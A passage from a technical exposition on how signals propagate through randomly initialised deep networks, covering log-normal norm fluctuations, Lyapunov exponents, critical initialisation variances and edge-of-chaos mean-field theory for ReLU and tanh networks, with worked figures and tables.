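Hanin and Nica proved their theorem for one fixed vector and left open how the norms of several vectors vary together. Celli proved that if the width goes to infinity first, the outputs for several inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution with an error of order 1/√N, under extra conditions on the activation function and the limiting covariances.

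If width and depth grow together, Li and Nica's approach with Roy has to follow the inner products between the activations for every pair of inputs. For a plain ReLU network these have no continuous limit like geometric Brownian motion. Li and colleagues explain the obstacle through the correlation ρ between two activation vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them. In a very wide layer, ρ becomes

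(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ arccos(−ρ))/π.

A correlation of 0.3 thus rises to 0.48 in a single layer, however wide the layer is. A continuous limit requires the change per layer to shrink as the width grows, but this change stays the same size, so the correlation jumps to one immediately on the scale of t. Li and colleagues obtained a continuous limit only by making the activation function closer to linear as the width increased.

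They also simulated 8,192 ReLU networks with 150 layers of 150 neurons. The correlation approached one faster than the infinite-width formula predicts, and a recursion that included each layer's random fluctuations matched the simulations much better. Once two activation vectors point in nearly the same direction, later layers multiply their lengths by nearly the same factor. The log-norms for different inputs to one network therefore rise and fall largely together, so averaging over a data set does not remove the fluctuations.

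### Fixed width and growing depth

When the width is fixed, the ordinary central limit theorem applies to networks with Gaussian weights, because the changes in the log norm from layer to layer are exactly independent. Gürbüzbalaban and Hu proved that the log norm of a ReLU network's output, centred by its mean and divided by √L, approaches a Gaussian as the depth L grows, conditional on the output being non-zero. They gave the variance exactly, and proved the same for leaky ReLU and linear networks without this condition. The Berry–Esseen theorem extends these results to finite depth by bounding the error of the Gaussian approximation. In Gürbüzbalaban and Hu's plots for networks with 100 layers of 64 neurons, the distribution already had a Gaussian shape.

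In narrow networks, the exact mean and variance matter more as the depth L increases. For a ReLU network of width 10, the exact drift is −0.307 per layer, whereas the leading-order value is −0.25. The error in the predicted mean grows in proportion to L, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √L, so after about 260 layers the predicted mean is one standard deviation too high, even though the distribution is still close to a Gaussian.

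Kogler and colleagues extended the theory of leaky ReLU networks beyond Gaussian weights. Their law of large numbers states that, in almost every random network, the logarithm of the norm divided by the depth L approaches the same number, the Lyapunov exponent, for every nonzero input. Their central limit theorem states that the logarithm's deviations from L times this exponent, divided by √L, approach a Gaussian distribution. Both theorems hold for orthogonal weights, and for independent weights whose probability densities are bounded, are positive near zero and have a finite second moment.

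The proof separates each activation vector into its direction and its length. As with Gaussian weights, the incoming length has no effect on the next step of the walk, but the incoming direction now does. Kogler and colleagues showed that a single layer has a fixed positive chance of replacing the direction with a random one that does not depend on the input. The influence of the initial direction therefore decays exponentially with depth, and steps far apart are almost independent. The classical theory of matrix products treats a vector and its negative as the same direction, but the new proof has to distinguish them because a leaky ReLU acts on them differently.

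The condition that weights can take either sign is necessary. Suppose all weights are uniform between zero and some positive number, and the leaky ReLU has slope a between zero and one. An input with only positive entries stays positive, so the network acts on it linearly. An input with only negative entries stays negative, and every layer shrinks it by an extra factor of a. The two inputs have different long-run growth rates, and an input with mixed signs can end up with either.

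### Silent layers and saturating activations

A ReLU network has no finite Lyapunov exponent without the condition of a nonzero output. Without biases, a single silent layer, one whose neurons all output zero, makes the network's output zero. From the probability of 2^(−N) for one such layer, Gürbüzbalaban and Hu derive the probability that the output is zero after L layers:

1 − (1 − 2^(−N))^L.

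The probability that a ReLU network's activations have all become zero tends to one as the depth L grows, whatever the weight variance. This has happened in half of all networks of width 10 by about 710 layers, and in half of those of width 20 by about 730,000. At 5,000 layers and width 10, the Gaussian conditional on nonzero activations describes fewer than one network in a hundred. In a leaky ReLU layer, when all the preactivations are negative, the log norm falls by a large but finite amount, so the limit theorems still hold.

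Kogler and colleagues' simulations showed that the central limit theorem can also fail in tanh networks. It fails because each step depends on the length of the incoming signal. If the weights are large enough to sustain a signal of steady size, the variance of its log length levels off with depth, so a log-normal distribution whose variance keeps growing would greatly overstate the fluctuations. If the weights are so small that the signal shrinks towards zero, tanh soon becomes almost linear, and the walk should behave as it does in a linear network.

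### Tails and high moments

Even where the log-normal approximation is good, it is more accurate near the centre of the distribution than in the tails. The logarithm of a layer's random factor is skewed downward, because the factor can fall close to zero, which makes its logarithm very negative, while a comparably large positive logarithm is far less likely. In a ReLU network with Gaussian weights, the skewness of the log-norm after L layers of N neurons is about −2.8/√(LN), or −0.012 for 500 layers of 100 neurons. Skewness this small hardly changes the middle of the distribution, but its effect grows towards the tails. Very small norms are more common than under a log-normal distribution, and very large ones are rarer.

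High moments depend on the upper tail, so they show the error clearly. The linear network with 500 layers of 100 neurons and σ_w² = 1 has an exact formula for the k-th moment of the factor by which it multiplies the squared norm:

[(1 + 2/N)(1 + 4/N) … (1 + 2(k − 1)/N)]^L.

For k = 2 this gives about 20,000, and the log-normal gives 22,000. For k = 10, the log-normal value is too large by a factor of about 200 billion. The k-th moment of a log-normal quantity comes mainly from networks where the quantity's logarithm is k√β standard deviations above its mean. Here √β is about 3.2, so even the second moment depends mainly on networks more than six standard deviations above the mean, about one in several billion.

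Hanin and Nica's formula for the kth moment applies only if k(k − 1)/2 is less than the width of the narrowest layer, which means k ≤ 14 at a width of 100, and the constant in its error term depends on k. Their bound on the distribution gives no useful information about rare events, because it limits the absolute error in a probability. An error of one percentage point, for example, is ten thousand times the probability of a one-in-a-million event.

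## Why does the signal shrink in most networks when its average is preserved?

He initialisation keeps the average squared norm the same at every depth, but the log of the norm follows a random walk with negative drift, so the signal shrinks in a typical network. A few networks with very large norms keep the average from falling.

### A factor of 1.1 or 0.9

Caesar gives an example in which each layer multiplies a quantity by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average factor is one, so the mean over networks never changes. After two layers the four equally likely results are 1.21, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.81, which average to one, but three of the four are below one.

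Over 100 layers, the median network has 50 factors of 1.1 and 50 of 0.9, and ends at 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. A network needs at least 53 factors of 1.1 to finish above its starting value, and about 31 per cent of networks have that many. After 1,000 layers, the median is 0.0066 and only about 5 per cent of networks finish above their starting value. The mean is still exactly one, but half of it comes from networks with at least 550 factors of 1.1. Fewer than one in a thousand networks have that many, and in each of them the quantity has grown at least about 150-fold.

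### One hundred layers of one hundred ReLU neurons

Consider a ReLU network with He initialisation, N = 100 and L = 100. Let X be the logarithm of the output's squared norm relative to the input's. Over 100 layers, the drift of −0.025 and the step variance of 0.05 give X a mean of −2.5 and a variance of 5. The median squared norm is e^(−2.5), or 0.08, but the mean of the log-normal distribution is

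exp(−2.5 + 5/2) = e⁰ = 1.

A network reaches this mean if X is at least zero, which is 2.5/√5 = 1.12 standard deviations above the average of X. A Gaussian variable is at least that far above its average 13 per cent of the time.

Weighting each network by its squared norm, e^X, shows which networks contribute most to the mean. For a Gaussian X, this weighting moves the centre of the distribution up by the variance, from −2.5 to +2.5, and leaves its width unchanged. Half of the mean therefore comes from the 1.3 per cent of networks whose squared norm is above e^(2.5), or about 12. The 87 per cent of networks that end below the mean contribute only 13 per cent of it.

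The same calculation works for any depth-to-width ratio:

| L/N | Median squared norm | Networks that reach the mean | Networks that supply half of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 46% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 36% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.007 | 6% | 0.08% |

Even a simulation can be misleading for the last row. Half of the mean comes from networks so rare that a random sample of 100 has a 92 per cent chance of containing none of them, so the sample's average will usually be well below one.

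### The Lyapunov exponent

The Lyapunov exponent, which is half the drift, comes from the theory of random matrices. For a network without biases, it is

λ = lim (1/L) ln ‖h_L‖ as L → ∞.

In 1960 Furstenberg and Kesten proved that the corresponding limit exists for the norm of a product of independent random matrices with the same distribution, provided that the positive part of the logarithm of one matrix's norm has a finite average. With probability one, every draw of the matrices gives the same limit. *Impurity models and products of random matrices* (2016) defines the exponent for a fixed starting vector and notes that it does not depend on how length is measured. Any two measures of length differ by at most a constant factor, and the logarithm of that constant divided by L tends to zero as L grows.

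Lyapunov exponents are usually hard to calculate, because the growth at each step depends on the direction of the vector, which depends on all the earlier matrices. But Cohen and Newman pointed out that if a random matrix W stretches every unit vector u by a factor with the same distribution, λ is the average of ln ‖Wu‖ over a single layer. Gaussian matrices have this property. In a linear network of width 2 with LeCun initialisation, the exponent is −γ/2, or −0.289, where γ is Euler's constant, and the typical norm falls by a quarter at every layer. Jeffrey Lagarias's *Euler's constant* (2013), a survey of the number's history, includes Cohen and Newman's theorem because γ appears in such exponents.

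For leaky ReLU networks with Gaussian weights, halving the drift formula of Kogler and colleagues gives

λ = ½ ln(σ_w²/N) + I(N, a),

where I(N, a) is half the integral in that formula and depends only on the width and the slope. The table gives their exponents for a slope of 0.1, with weights scaled to preserve the average squared norm. The last two columns follow from the Gaussian exponents.

| Width | λ, Gaussian weights | λ, orthogonal weights | Typical length after 100 layers | Increase in σ_w² that makes λ zero |
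|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.822 | −0.533 | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | ×5.2 |
| 8 | −0.188 | −0.123 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | ×1.46 |
| 16 | −0.085 | −0.053 | 0.0002 | ×1.19 |
| 64 | −0.020 | −0.012 | 0.14 | ×1.04 |
| 1,024 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.9 | ×1.002 |

Orthogonal weights give smaller exponents because they stretch every vector equally, so only the activation function makes the norm fluctuate. Kogler and colleagues obtained the orthogonal case from the Gaussian one. A Gaussian matrix gives a unit vector a uniformly random direction and a random length. An orthogonal matrix also randomises the direction but fixes the length, so the exponent loses I(N, 1), the part due to the random length. In wide layers this leaves −(C − 2)/(4N) instead of −C/(4N), where C is the constant in the step variance. For slopes near zero, C is close to 5, so the orthogonal exponent is about three fifths of the Gaussian one.

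### A critical variance for every moment

Between the mean squared norm and the typical norm there is a continuous range of other averages. Gürbüzbalaban and Hu studied the moment of order s, which is the average of ‖h_L‖^s over networks, for any positive s. Each layer multiplies this moment by a constant, and exactly one weight variance makes the constant equal one. For wide ReLU layers, they found that this critical variance is approximately

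2/N + 5(2 − s)/(2N²).

The log-norm walk gives the same result. If the log squared norm has drift μ and step variance v, the moment of order s changes by a factor of about exp(sμ/2 + s²v/8) per layer. It stays constant if μ = −sv/4. For a ReLU network, μ = ln(σ_w²/2) − 5/(2N) and v = 5/N, so the condition becomes

ln(σ_w²/2) = 5(2 − s)/(4N).

Solving for σ_w² to first order in 1/N and dividing by N gives the formula above.

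Setting s = 2 gives He's rule. As s approaches zero, the critical variance approaches 2/N + 5/N², which preserves the typical norm. This is because ‖h‖^s ≈ 1 + s ln ‖h‖ for small s, so keeping the average of ‖h‖^s constant keeps the average of ln ‖h‖ constant. Kogler and colleagues' expansion gives a matching result for the leaky ReLU. As its slope goes to zero, their exponent is zero at σ_w² ≈ 2e^(5/(2N)), or about 2 + 5/N. For an exact ReLU, the limit as s approaches zero applies only to networks with a nonzero output, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

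The critical variance, which preserves the moment of order s, falls as s rises. At that variance, all higher moments therefore grow exponentially with depth and all lower ones shrink. Under He's rule, the average norm vanishes, the average squared norm stays constant and the average fourth power of the norm explodes. At the variance that preserves the typical norm, every positive moment explodes. The table shows the size of these effects relative to the input for N = L = 100. It uses the log-normal approximation, which overstates the fourth powers by up to about 20 per cent.

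| Order preserved | Weight variance | Median squared norm | Mean norm | Mean squared norm | Mean fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2 (He) | 0.0200 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 1 | 150 |
| s = 1 | 0.02025 | 0.29 | 1 | 3.5 | 1,800 |
| s → 0 (typical value) | 0.0205 | 1 | 1.9 | 12 | 22,000 |

An increase of 2.5 per cent in the weight variance thus raises the median twelvefold.

Dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random, makes the correction larger. If each neuron stays on with probability q and the remaining signals are scaled up by 1/q, Gürbüzbalaban and Hu's critical variance becomes 2q/N + (2 − s)(6 − q)/(2N²). At a width of 100, the variance that preserves the typical signal exceeds the one that preserves the mean by 2.5 per cent without dropout and by 5.5 per cent when half the neurons are off.

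They also examined linear networks with fresh Gaussian noise added to the activations at every layer. If the weights preserve a moment of order s between 0 and 2, the signal from the input still decays to zero, but the noise keeps the activations from vanishing. The distribution of the activations settles into a steady one with a heavy tail, and all its moments above order s are infinite. The tail arises because occasional runs of layers multiply the noise by large factors.

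### Kurtosis and the empirical variance

*The Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Deep ReLU Networks* (Grzejdziak-Zdziarski, Tax and Loog, 2026) describes the same gap using the outputs of individual neurons. It distinguishes the theoretical variance of an output, taken over all random networks and inputs, from the empirical variance in a finite sample. He initialisation keeps the theoretical variance constant, but the paper proves that the output's kurtosis grows without limit as depth increases, provided that the layer widths are at least two and stay bounded. For a variable with mean zero, kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the squared variance.

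Their proof uses a recursion for the kurtosis and the covariance between the squares of two neurons in the same layer. With Gaussian weights and a ReLU, the recursion reduces to multiplication by 1 + 5/N at each layer, so the kurtosis after L layers is about 3(1 + 5/N)^L. In wide layers, this matches the factor of 3e^β from the log-normal theory. The kurtosis is about 400 for 100 layers of 100 neurons, and more than 10¹⁸ for 100 layers of 10 neurons.

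They conclude from this that the empirical variance must go to zero, but kurtosis alone does not imply that. A variable that nearly always equals 1 or −1, with a very rare and very large outlier, can have arbitrarily large kurtosis, yet almost every sample has a variance close to one. Their argument fills this gap by approximating the empirical variance with a gamma distribution. It also treats the outputs in a sample as independent, although the outputs for a data set all come from one network and share its weights. The negative drift is a firmer reason for the outputs to shrink, because it makes the norm of the activations fall towards zero in almost every network.

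Their simulations fit this explanation. They initialised 10,000 networks with 100 layers of 10 neurons under each of several rules, and measured the variance of one output over the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Under the rules of Glorot and He, orthogonal initialisation and a related method called GSM, at least 90 per cent of networks had an empirical variance below 0.001 after 80 layers. Even the variance exceeded by only one network in a thousand fell steadily after layer 40. In the log-norm walk, a network that stays z standard deviations above the mean has a log squared norm of

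−5L/(2N) + z√(5L/N),

which peaks at L = z²N/5. For the top one in a thousand, z is 3.09, so the peak comes at a depth of about 1.9 times the width, or 19 layers in these networks. After that, the drift outweighs even very good luck.

Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and colleagues found the opposite failure with MetaInit, which adjusts the scale of the weights before training. The empirical variances exploded in the 1,000 networks they tested. Another method, ZerO, kept the variance constant after the first layer. It uses no random numbers and sets most layers to the identity, so no random factors accumulate.

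### Choosing a criterion for one network

Caesar argues that the weight variance should preserve the typical value, because someone who trains a single network gets only one draw from the distribution. For N = L = 100, He's rule shrinks the squared norm by more than a factor of ten in 54 per cent of ReLU networks and enlarges it by that much in 1.6 per cent. With the variance that preserves the typical value, both figures are 15 per cent. The share of networks that stay within a factor of ten of the starting value rises from 45 to 70 per cent. No other weight variance gives a higher share, because an interval of fixed width contains the most probability under a Gaussian when it is centred on the mean.

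This choice makes large growth about ten times as common, which is a drawback if exploding signals do more damage than vanishing ones. An intermediate criterion limits both explosion and vanishing. With s = 1, the signal shrinks more than tenfold in 32 per cent of networks and grows more than tenfold in 6 per cent. Gürbüzbalaban and Hu used values near s = 1 in their training experiments.

None of these choices narrows the distribution. Even with zero drift, the log squared norm of a ReLU network has a standard deviation of √(5L/N).

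Kogler and colleagues call the choice λ = 0 "Lyapunov initialisation". Sussillo and Abbott used the same criterion, but the integral makes it exact at every width for leaky ReLU networks. For Gaussian weights, the required standard deviation is e^(−I(N, a)). To deal with the remaining spread, Kogler and colleagues also proposed sampled Lyapunov initialisation, which draws a number of candidate networks proportional to √L and keeps the one whose average output norm over the inputs is closest to one.

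The number √L comes from the spread of the distribution. When the drift is zero, the chance that the output norm falls in a fixed range around one decreases as 1/√L, so √L candidates keep the chance of at least one success roughly constant. For example, with an input of length one, about 16 per cent of leaky ReLU networks of width 100 with a slope near zero have an output norm between 0.8 and 1.25 after 100 layers. The chance that at least one of ten candidates falls in that range is 82 per cent. After 1,000 layers, only 5 per cent of networks fall in the range, but the chance that at least one of 32 candidates does is still 81 per cent.

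Selecting networks by their output controls the middle layers less tightly. A random walk that must return to its starting value can still move away from it in between, and halfway through the network its variance is half what it would be without the selection. In the 100-layer example, the norm at layer 50 is typically off by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, compared with 2.2 for a network chosen at random.

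## What is the edge of chaos?

Mean-field theory takes the width of the network to infinity. In this limit, the log-norm walk no longer fluctuates, so the size of the signal follows the same path in every network. The theory covers activation functions such as tanh, for which the steps of the walk are not independent, and it can be used to track two inputs at once.

A second input matters because a network's output has to depend on its input. In some networks, every layer brings the vectors for different inputs closer together, until the last layer receives almost the same vector for all of them, even if the norm is stable. In others, every layer moves the vectors further apart, so two nearly identical inputs end up with unrelated vectors. The edge of chaos is the boundary between these two kinds of network in the plane of weight and bias variances.

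### One input: the variance map

Let q be the mean square of a layer's pre-activations, ‖z‖²/N. In a very wide layer the pre-activations are Gaussian with mean zero and variance q, so each of them is √q times a standard Gaussian number, which we now call z. The next layer forms weighted sums of the activations φ(√q z), and its own mean square is

q → σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b².

This is the variance map. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) compared it with individual tanh networks of 1,000 neurons per layer and found a close match. Applying the map repeatedly shows how the variance changes with depth. The variance may approach a fixed point q*, a value the map leaves unchanged, or it may grow forever.

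For a ReLU the expectation is q/2, so the map is a straight line, q → σ_w²q/2 + σ_b². When σ_w² is below 2, the map has a fixed point at q* = σ_b²/(1 − σ_w²/2), which is zero without biases. For example, with σ_w² = 1.8 and σ_b² = 0.05, q converges to 0.5 from any starting value. When σ_w² = 2, q keeps its initial value if there are no biases, and otherwise increases by σ_b² at every layer, so it grows linearly with depth. When σ_w² is above 2, q grows exponentially with depth.

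Tanh behaves differently because its output stays between −1 and 1. The expectation of its square is therefore below one, so q cannot exceed σ_w² + σ_b² after the first layer. Large weights saturate the neurons but cannot make the signal explode. Small signals can still vanish, because tanh is almost linear near zero and, without biases, each layer multiplies a small q by about σ_w². If σ_w² is greater than one, small signals grow and large ones shrink until both reach a positive fixed point.

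| Fate of q | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishes | σ_w² < 2 and σ_b² = 0 | σ_w² ≤ 1 and σ_b² = 0 |
| Settles at a positive value | σ_w² < 2 and σ_b² > 0 | σ_w² > 1 or σ_b² > 0 |
| Keeps its starting value | σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0 | Never |
| Explodes | σ_w² > 2, or σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² > 0 | Never |

Tanh with σ_w² = 1 and zero biases is a borderline case. LeCun initialisation uses these values, and a linear network would preserve q exactly. The curvature of tanh removes a little of the signal at each layer. For small x, tanh²x ≈ x² − (2/3)x⁴, and the average of z⁴ is 3, so the map becomes

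q → q − 2q².

Taking reciprocals turns this into 1/q → 1/q + 2, to leading order. After l layers 1/q has grown by about 2l, so q is about 1/(2l) whatever its starting value. The decay slows because a smaller signal stays closer to the linear part of tanh. After 100 layers q is about 0.005 and a typical pre-activation is about 0.07, whereas at σ_w² = 0.9, 100 layers multiply q by less than 0.00003.

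Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, give the general rule for smooth activation functions with φ(0) = 0. If the weight variance exactly offsets the slope at zero, q decays as 1/(Al), where

A = −φ'''(0)/φ'(0) − ¾(φ''(0)/φ'(0))²,

provided that A is positive. It is 2 for tanh and 1 for the sine function.

### Two inputs: the growth factor

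Send two inputs through the same network, and let ρ be the correlation between their pre-activation vectors. Once both lengths have settled at q*, the next layer's correlation is

ρ → (σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σ_b²)/q*,

where u and v are Gaussian with variance q* and correlation ρ. A correlation of one is always a fixed point of this correlation map, since identical inputs stay identical. What matters is whether inputs that are almost identical move towards this point or away from it.

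Suppose that the two pre-activations at a neuron differ by a small amount δ. The activations then differ by about φ'δ, where φ' is the slope at that neuron. The next layer's weights mix these differences, and the biases cancel because both inputs receive the same ones. Each layer therefore multiplies a small squared distance by the growth factor

χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ'(√q* z)²].

Poole and colleagues identified two phases. If χ₁ is below one, the network is in the ordered phase, and any two inputs converge on the same vector. If χ₁ is above one, the network is in the chaotic phase, where nearby inputs separate until their correlation reaches a limit below one. That limit doesn't depend on how similar the inputs were initially. Larger weights lower it by driving inputs apart, and larger biases raise it by adding the same component to both.

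Three tanh networks with the same steady signal, q* = 0.5, show how little can be learned about this from the norm. The values come from evaluating the Gaussian averages numerically.

| Phase | σ_w² | σ_b² | χ₁ | Small squared distance after 50 layers | Final correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 1.52 | 0.084 | 0.90 | 0.005 times its start | 1 |
| Edge of chaos | 1.69 | 0.038 | 1 | unchanged | 1, reached slowly |
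| Chaotic | 1.83 | 0 | 1.08 | 52 times its start | 0 |

The signal has the same length at every depth in all three networks. But in the ordered network two inputs soon become hard to distinguish, and in the chaotic one even nearly identical inputs end up at right angles.

Poole and colleagues mainly studied how chaos can be useful. They sent a circle of inputs through random networks and tracked the curve it formed in later layers. In the ordered phase, the curve contracted towards a point. In the chaotic phase, it became increasingly tangled, and its total curvature grew exponentially with depth. Deep random networks can therefore compute functions that a shallow network could match only with an enormous number of neurons. But chaotic networks are also extremely sensitive to small changes in their input. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) note in *On the Impact of the Activation Function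 on Deep Neural Networks Training* that when width and depth are both infinite, the output of a chaotic tanh network is discontinuous at every input.

The transition was known before deep learning. In *Chaos in Random Neural Networks* (1988), Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers studied a continuous-time recurrent network with fixed random weights. They found that, in the limit of infinitely many tanh neurons, activity dies out if σ_w is below one and becomes chaotic if it is above one. A feedforward tanh network without biases has the same threshold. *Dropout Universality* (Fernandez Sarmiento, 2026) cites their paper as an origin of the edge of chaos, along with work by Norman Packard from the same year and a 2004 study of recurrent networks by Nils Bertschinger and Thomas Natschläger. Poole and colleagues called the chaos in feedforward networks transient because it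 lasts only as many steps as there are layers.

### How many layers the signal remembers

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned the two phases into a prediction about depth. Close to a fixed point, each layer multiplies the remaining deviation by a constant, so the deviation falls as e^(−l/ξ). The depth scale ξ is the number of layers over which it shrinks by a factor of e. The length of a signal has the depth scale

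ξ_q = −1/ln(χ₁ + σ_w² E[φ''(√q* z)φ(√q* z)]),

and in the ordered phase the correlation between two inputs has the depth scale

ξ_c = −1/ln χ₁.

In the chaotic phase, the slope of the correlation map at its lower fixed point takes the place of χ₁.

For tanh, the second term in ξ_q is negative because the function bends towards the horizontal axis on both sides of the origin. Lengths therefore settle faster than correlations. For the three networks with q* = 0.5, ξ_q is 1.4 layers in the ordered network, 1.7 at the edge and 1.9 in the chaotic network. The correlation depth scale is 9.5 layers in the ordered network, infinite at the edge and 27 layers in the chaotic network. Poole and colleagues also found that lengths settled faster in their networks, typically reaching their fixed point in about four layers, while correlations took about 20.

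Schoenholz and colleagues checked the formulas by iterating the two maps for weight variances from 0.1 to 3 and bias variances from 0.01 to 0.3. The iterates approached the fixed points exponentially over many orders of magnitude, and the measured depth scales agreed well with the predicted ones. They concluded that, away from the edge of chaos, information about the inputs can travel through only a limited number of layers, and that a network initialised close enough to the edge should be trainable at any depth. χ₁ also controls the size of the gradients.

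### Finding the boundary

For a smooth activation function, two equations determine a point on the boundary. The growth factor has to equal one, and q* has to be a fixed point of the variance map. Solving them for the variances is awkward, because q* depends on both. It is easier to choose q* first and read off the variances, as Caesar does:

σ_w² = 1/E[φ'(√q* z)²],  σ_b² = q* − σ_w² E[φ(√q* z)²].

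For tanh with q* = 0.5, numerical integration gives 0.592 for the average squared slope and 0.274 for the average squared activation. The weight variance is then 1/0.592 = 1.69, and the bias variance is 0.5 − 1.69 × 0.274, or about 0.038. The middle network in the earlier table uses these values.

Repeating this for every q* traces the whole curve. For tanh, the curve starts at σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0, where q* is zero, and moves towards larger weight and bias variances as q* grows. The zero-bias axis beyond σ_w² = 1 lies entirely in the chaotic phase, but χ₁ is only slightly above 1 near the start. Caesar's expansion near σ_w² = 1 is ln χ₁ ≈ (σ_w² − 1)²/3, so at σ_w² = 1.1 a small squared distance needs about 300 layers to grow by a factor of e.

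Hayou and colleagues use an iterative version of the calculation that starts from the bias variance. They also prove that the curve continues to arbitrarily large biases for tanh and similar bounded functions.

A ReLU network has a single critical point, (σ_w², σ_b²) = (2, 0), which is He initialisation. The average squared slope of a ReLU is one half whatever the size of the signal, so χ₁ = σ_w²/2, which equals one only when σ_w² = 2. At that weight variance, each layer adds σ_b² to the signal's variance, so the signal stays bounded only if σ_b² = 0. For a leaky ReLU, the critical weight variance is also the one that preserves the average squared norm.

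Hayou and colleagues call this point a "weak" edge of chaos because the variance map has no single fixed point there, and each input keeps its own length. ReLU networks also lack a chaotic phase like that of tanh networks. Without biases, a change in σ_w² multiplies both activation vectors by the same number and leaves the angle between them unchanged. At σ_w² = 3, the distance between two inputs grows exponentially, but their lengths grow faster, so the correlation still tends to one.

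### What happens on the boundary

An infinite depth scale means that the exponential decay has stopped. It does not mean that correlations stay where they are. When χ₁ = 1, a small squared distance is constant only to leading order, and the curvature of the activation function causes a slower loss. Let ε = 1 − ρ be the decorrelation of two inputs. For smooth activation functions, each layer changes it by

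ε → ε − κε², where κ = ½σ_w² q* E[φ''(√q* z)²].

This has the same form as the decay of a tanh signal at σ_w² = 1, and reciprocals again solve it. After l layers,

ε_l ≈ ε₀/(1 + κε₀l),

which tends to 1/(κl) regardless of ε₀. Hayou and colleagues proved this limit in 2019. On the edge of chaos the inputs still converge on one another, and the network gradually forgets how similar they were at the start. In the tanh network with q* = 0.5, κ is 0.137. Two pairs of inputs with initial correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 have correlations of about 0.94 and 0.96 after 100 layers.

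The rate varies greatly along the boundary:

| q* | σ_w² | σ_b² | κ | Approximate correlation after 100 layers, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.0008 | 0.013 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.137 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 1.98 | 0.099 | 0.247 | 0.96 |

Inputs stay distinct through the most layers near the start of the curve, where the biases and the signal are small. Hayou and colleagues proved that 1/κ goes to infinity as the bias variance goes to zero along the edge, and they suggested choosing the bias variance so that 1/κ is about equal to the depth. This slows the loss of information by making each layer almost linear. Caesar gives κ ≈ 2q*² for tanh when q* is small, so a network of 1,000 layers would need q* of about 0.02. A typical pre-activation is then about 0.15, where tanh differs from a straight line by less than one per cent.

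ReLU networks lose the differences between inputs faster. Two signals that lie on opposite sides of zero at some neuron receive different treatment, since one passes through and the ReLU removes the other. If two inputs have a small decorrelation ε, this happens at a fraction of neurons proportional to √ε, and the squared difference at each of those neurons is proportional to ε. The correction is therefore of order ε^(3/2), which is larger than ε² when ε is small. Hayou and colleagues found that

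1 − ρ_l ≈ 9π²/(2l²).

The angle between two activation vectors is about 3π/l radians after l layers. At 100 layers, this is about five degrees, compared with about 22 degrees for tanh with q* = 0.5.

The ReLU's faster rate comes from its kink, not from its lack of saturation. Hard tanh, which equals z between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range, has kinks but also saturates. *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows that its edge of chaos is a curve, as for ordinary tanh. But the second derivative of its correlation map diverges as 1/√(1 − ρ) near perfect correlation, as for a ReLU, so the decorrelation again falls as 1/l².

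### The endpoint of the line

The claim that information can travel to any depth at the edge of chaos needs qualifying, because at every point on the tanh boundary with a positive q*, all correlations slowly approach one as depth increases. Combette and colleagues asked where correlations can still depend on the inputs at infinite depth. They took the width to infinity before the depth and considered bounded, smooth activation functions such as tanh and sine.

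They found that q* has to be zero, which leaves only part of the zero-bias axis. Correlations can survive anywhere on the axis with σ_w below 1/φ'(0), because both the lengths and the inner product of the two vectors go to zero at the same rate and their ratio can approach any value. But the decay is exponential, and the computer runs out of precision. In a sine network with σ_w² = 1/3 and no biases, the measured correlations fell to zero after a few dozen layers for this reason. The decay is slow enough to be usable only at the endpoint,

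σ_w = 1/φ'(0),  σ_b = 0,

where the edge of chaos meets the axis. For tanh this is the borderline case with the 1/(2l) decay.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) reaches the same point by requiring a critical network to preserve both the squared distance between nearby inputs and the difference between their squared lengths. Each layer multiplies the squared distance by χ₁ and the difference in squared lengths by the slope of the variance map. On the tanh boundary, both factors equal one only at the endpoint. At q* = 0.5, for example, χ₁ is one but the slope is 0.55, so less than one per cent of a difference in squared length remains after eight layers.

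Correlations survive there because the changes to them shrink quickly with depth. Suppose that φ''(0) = 0, as it is for tanh and sine, and let q₁ and q₂ be the mean squares for the two inputs. In a tanh network at the endpoint, each layer multiplies q₁ by about 1 − 2q₁, q₂ by about 1 − 2q₂, and the two inputs' inner product by about 1 − q₁ − q₂. To this order, √(q₁q₂) is also multiplied by 1 − q₁ − q₂. The correlation is the inner product divided by √(q₁q₂), so each layer changes it only by terms of order q². Since q falls as 1/(2l), those terms fall as 1/l², and their sum over infinitely many layers is finite.

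With the sine function, each layer changes the correlation ρ between two inputs of equal norm to exactly sinh(ρq)/sinh(q). Starting from q = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.44 after one layer and then approaches about 0.41. It changes less for inputs with smaller norms. Combette and colleagues found that the final correlation stays fairly close to the initial one when the two norms are equal, even for q of order one, but that large or very different norms reduce it considerably.

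If φ''(0) is not zero, the correlation changes by terms of order 1/l, whose sum diverges. The final correlation no longer depends on the input, so the network loses information about the input. Combette and colleagues show that the final correlation must be either 1/2 or 1. They describe this as inputs collapsing onto the same output, but for distinct inputs of equal length their recursion leads to 1/2. The change per layer is proportional to (1 − ρ)(1 − 2ρ), which raises correlations below 1/2 and lowers those between 1/2 and 1.

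These results concern infinite depth. At finite depth, a point further along the boundary also keeps inputs distinct if κL is small. The endpoint is therefore the limit of the trade-off in the table. The network preserves information there because the signal shrinks until the deeper layers are practically linear.

### Dropout removes the critical point

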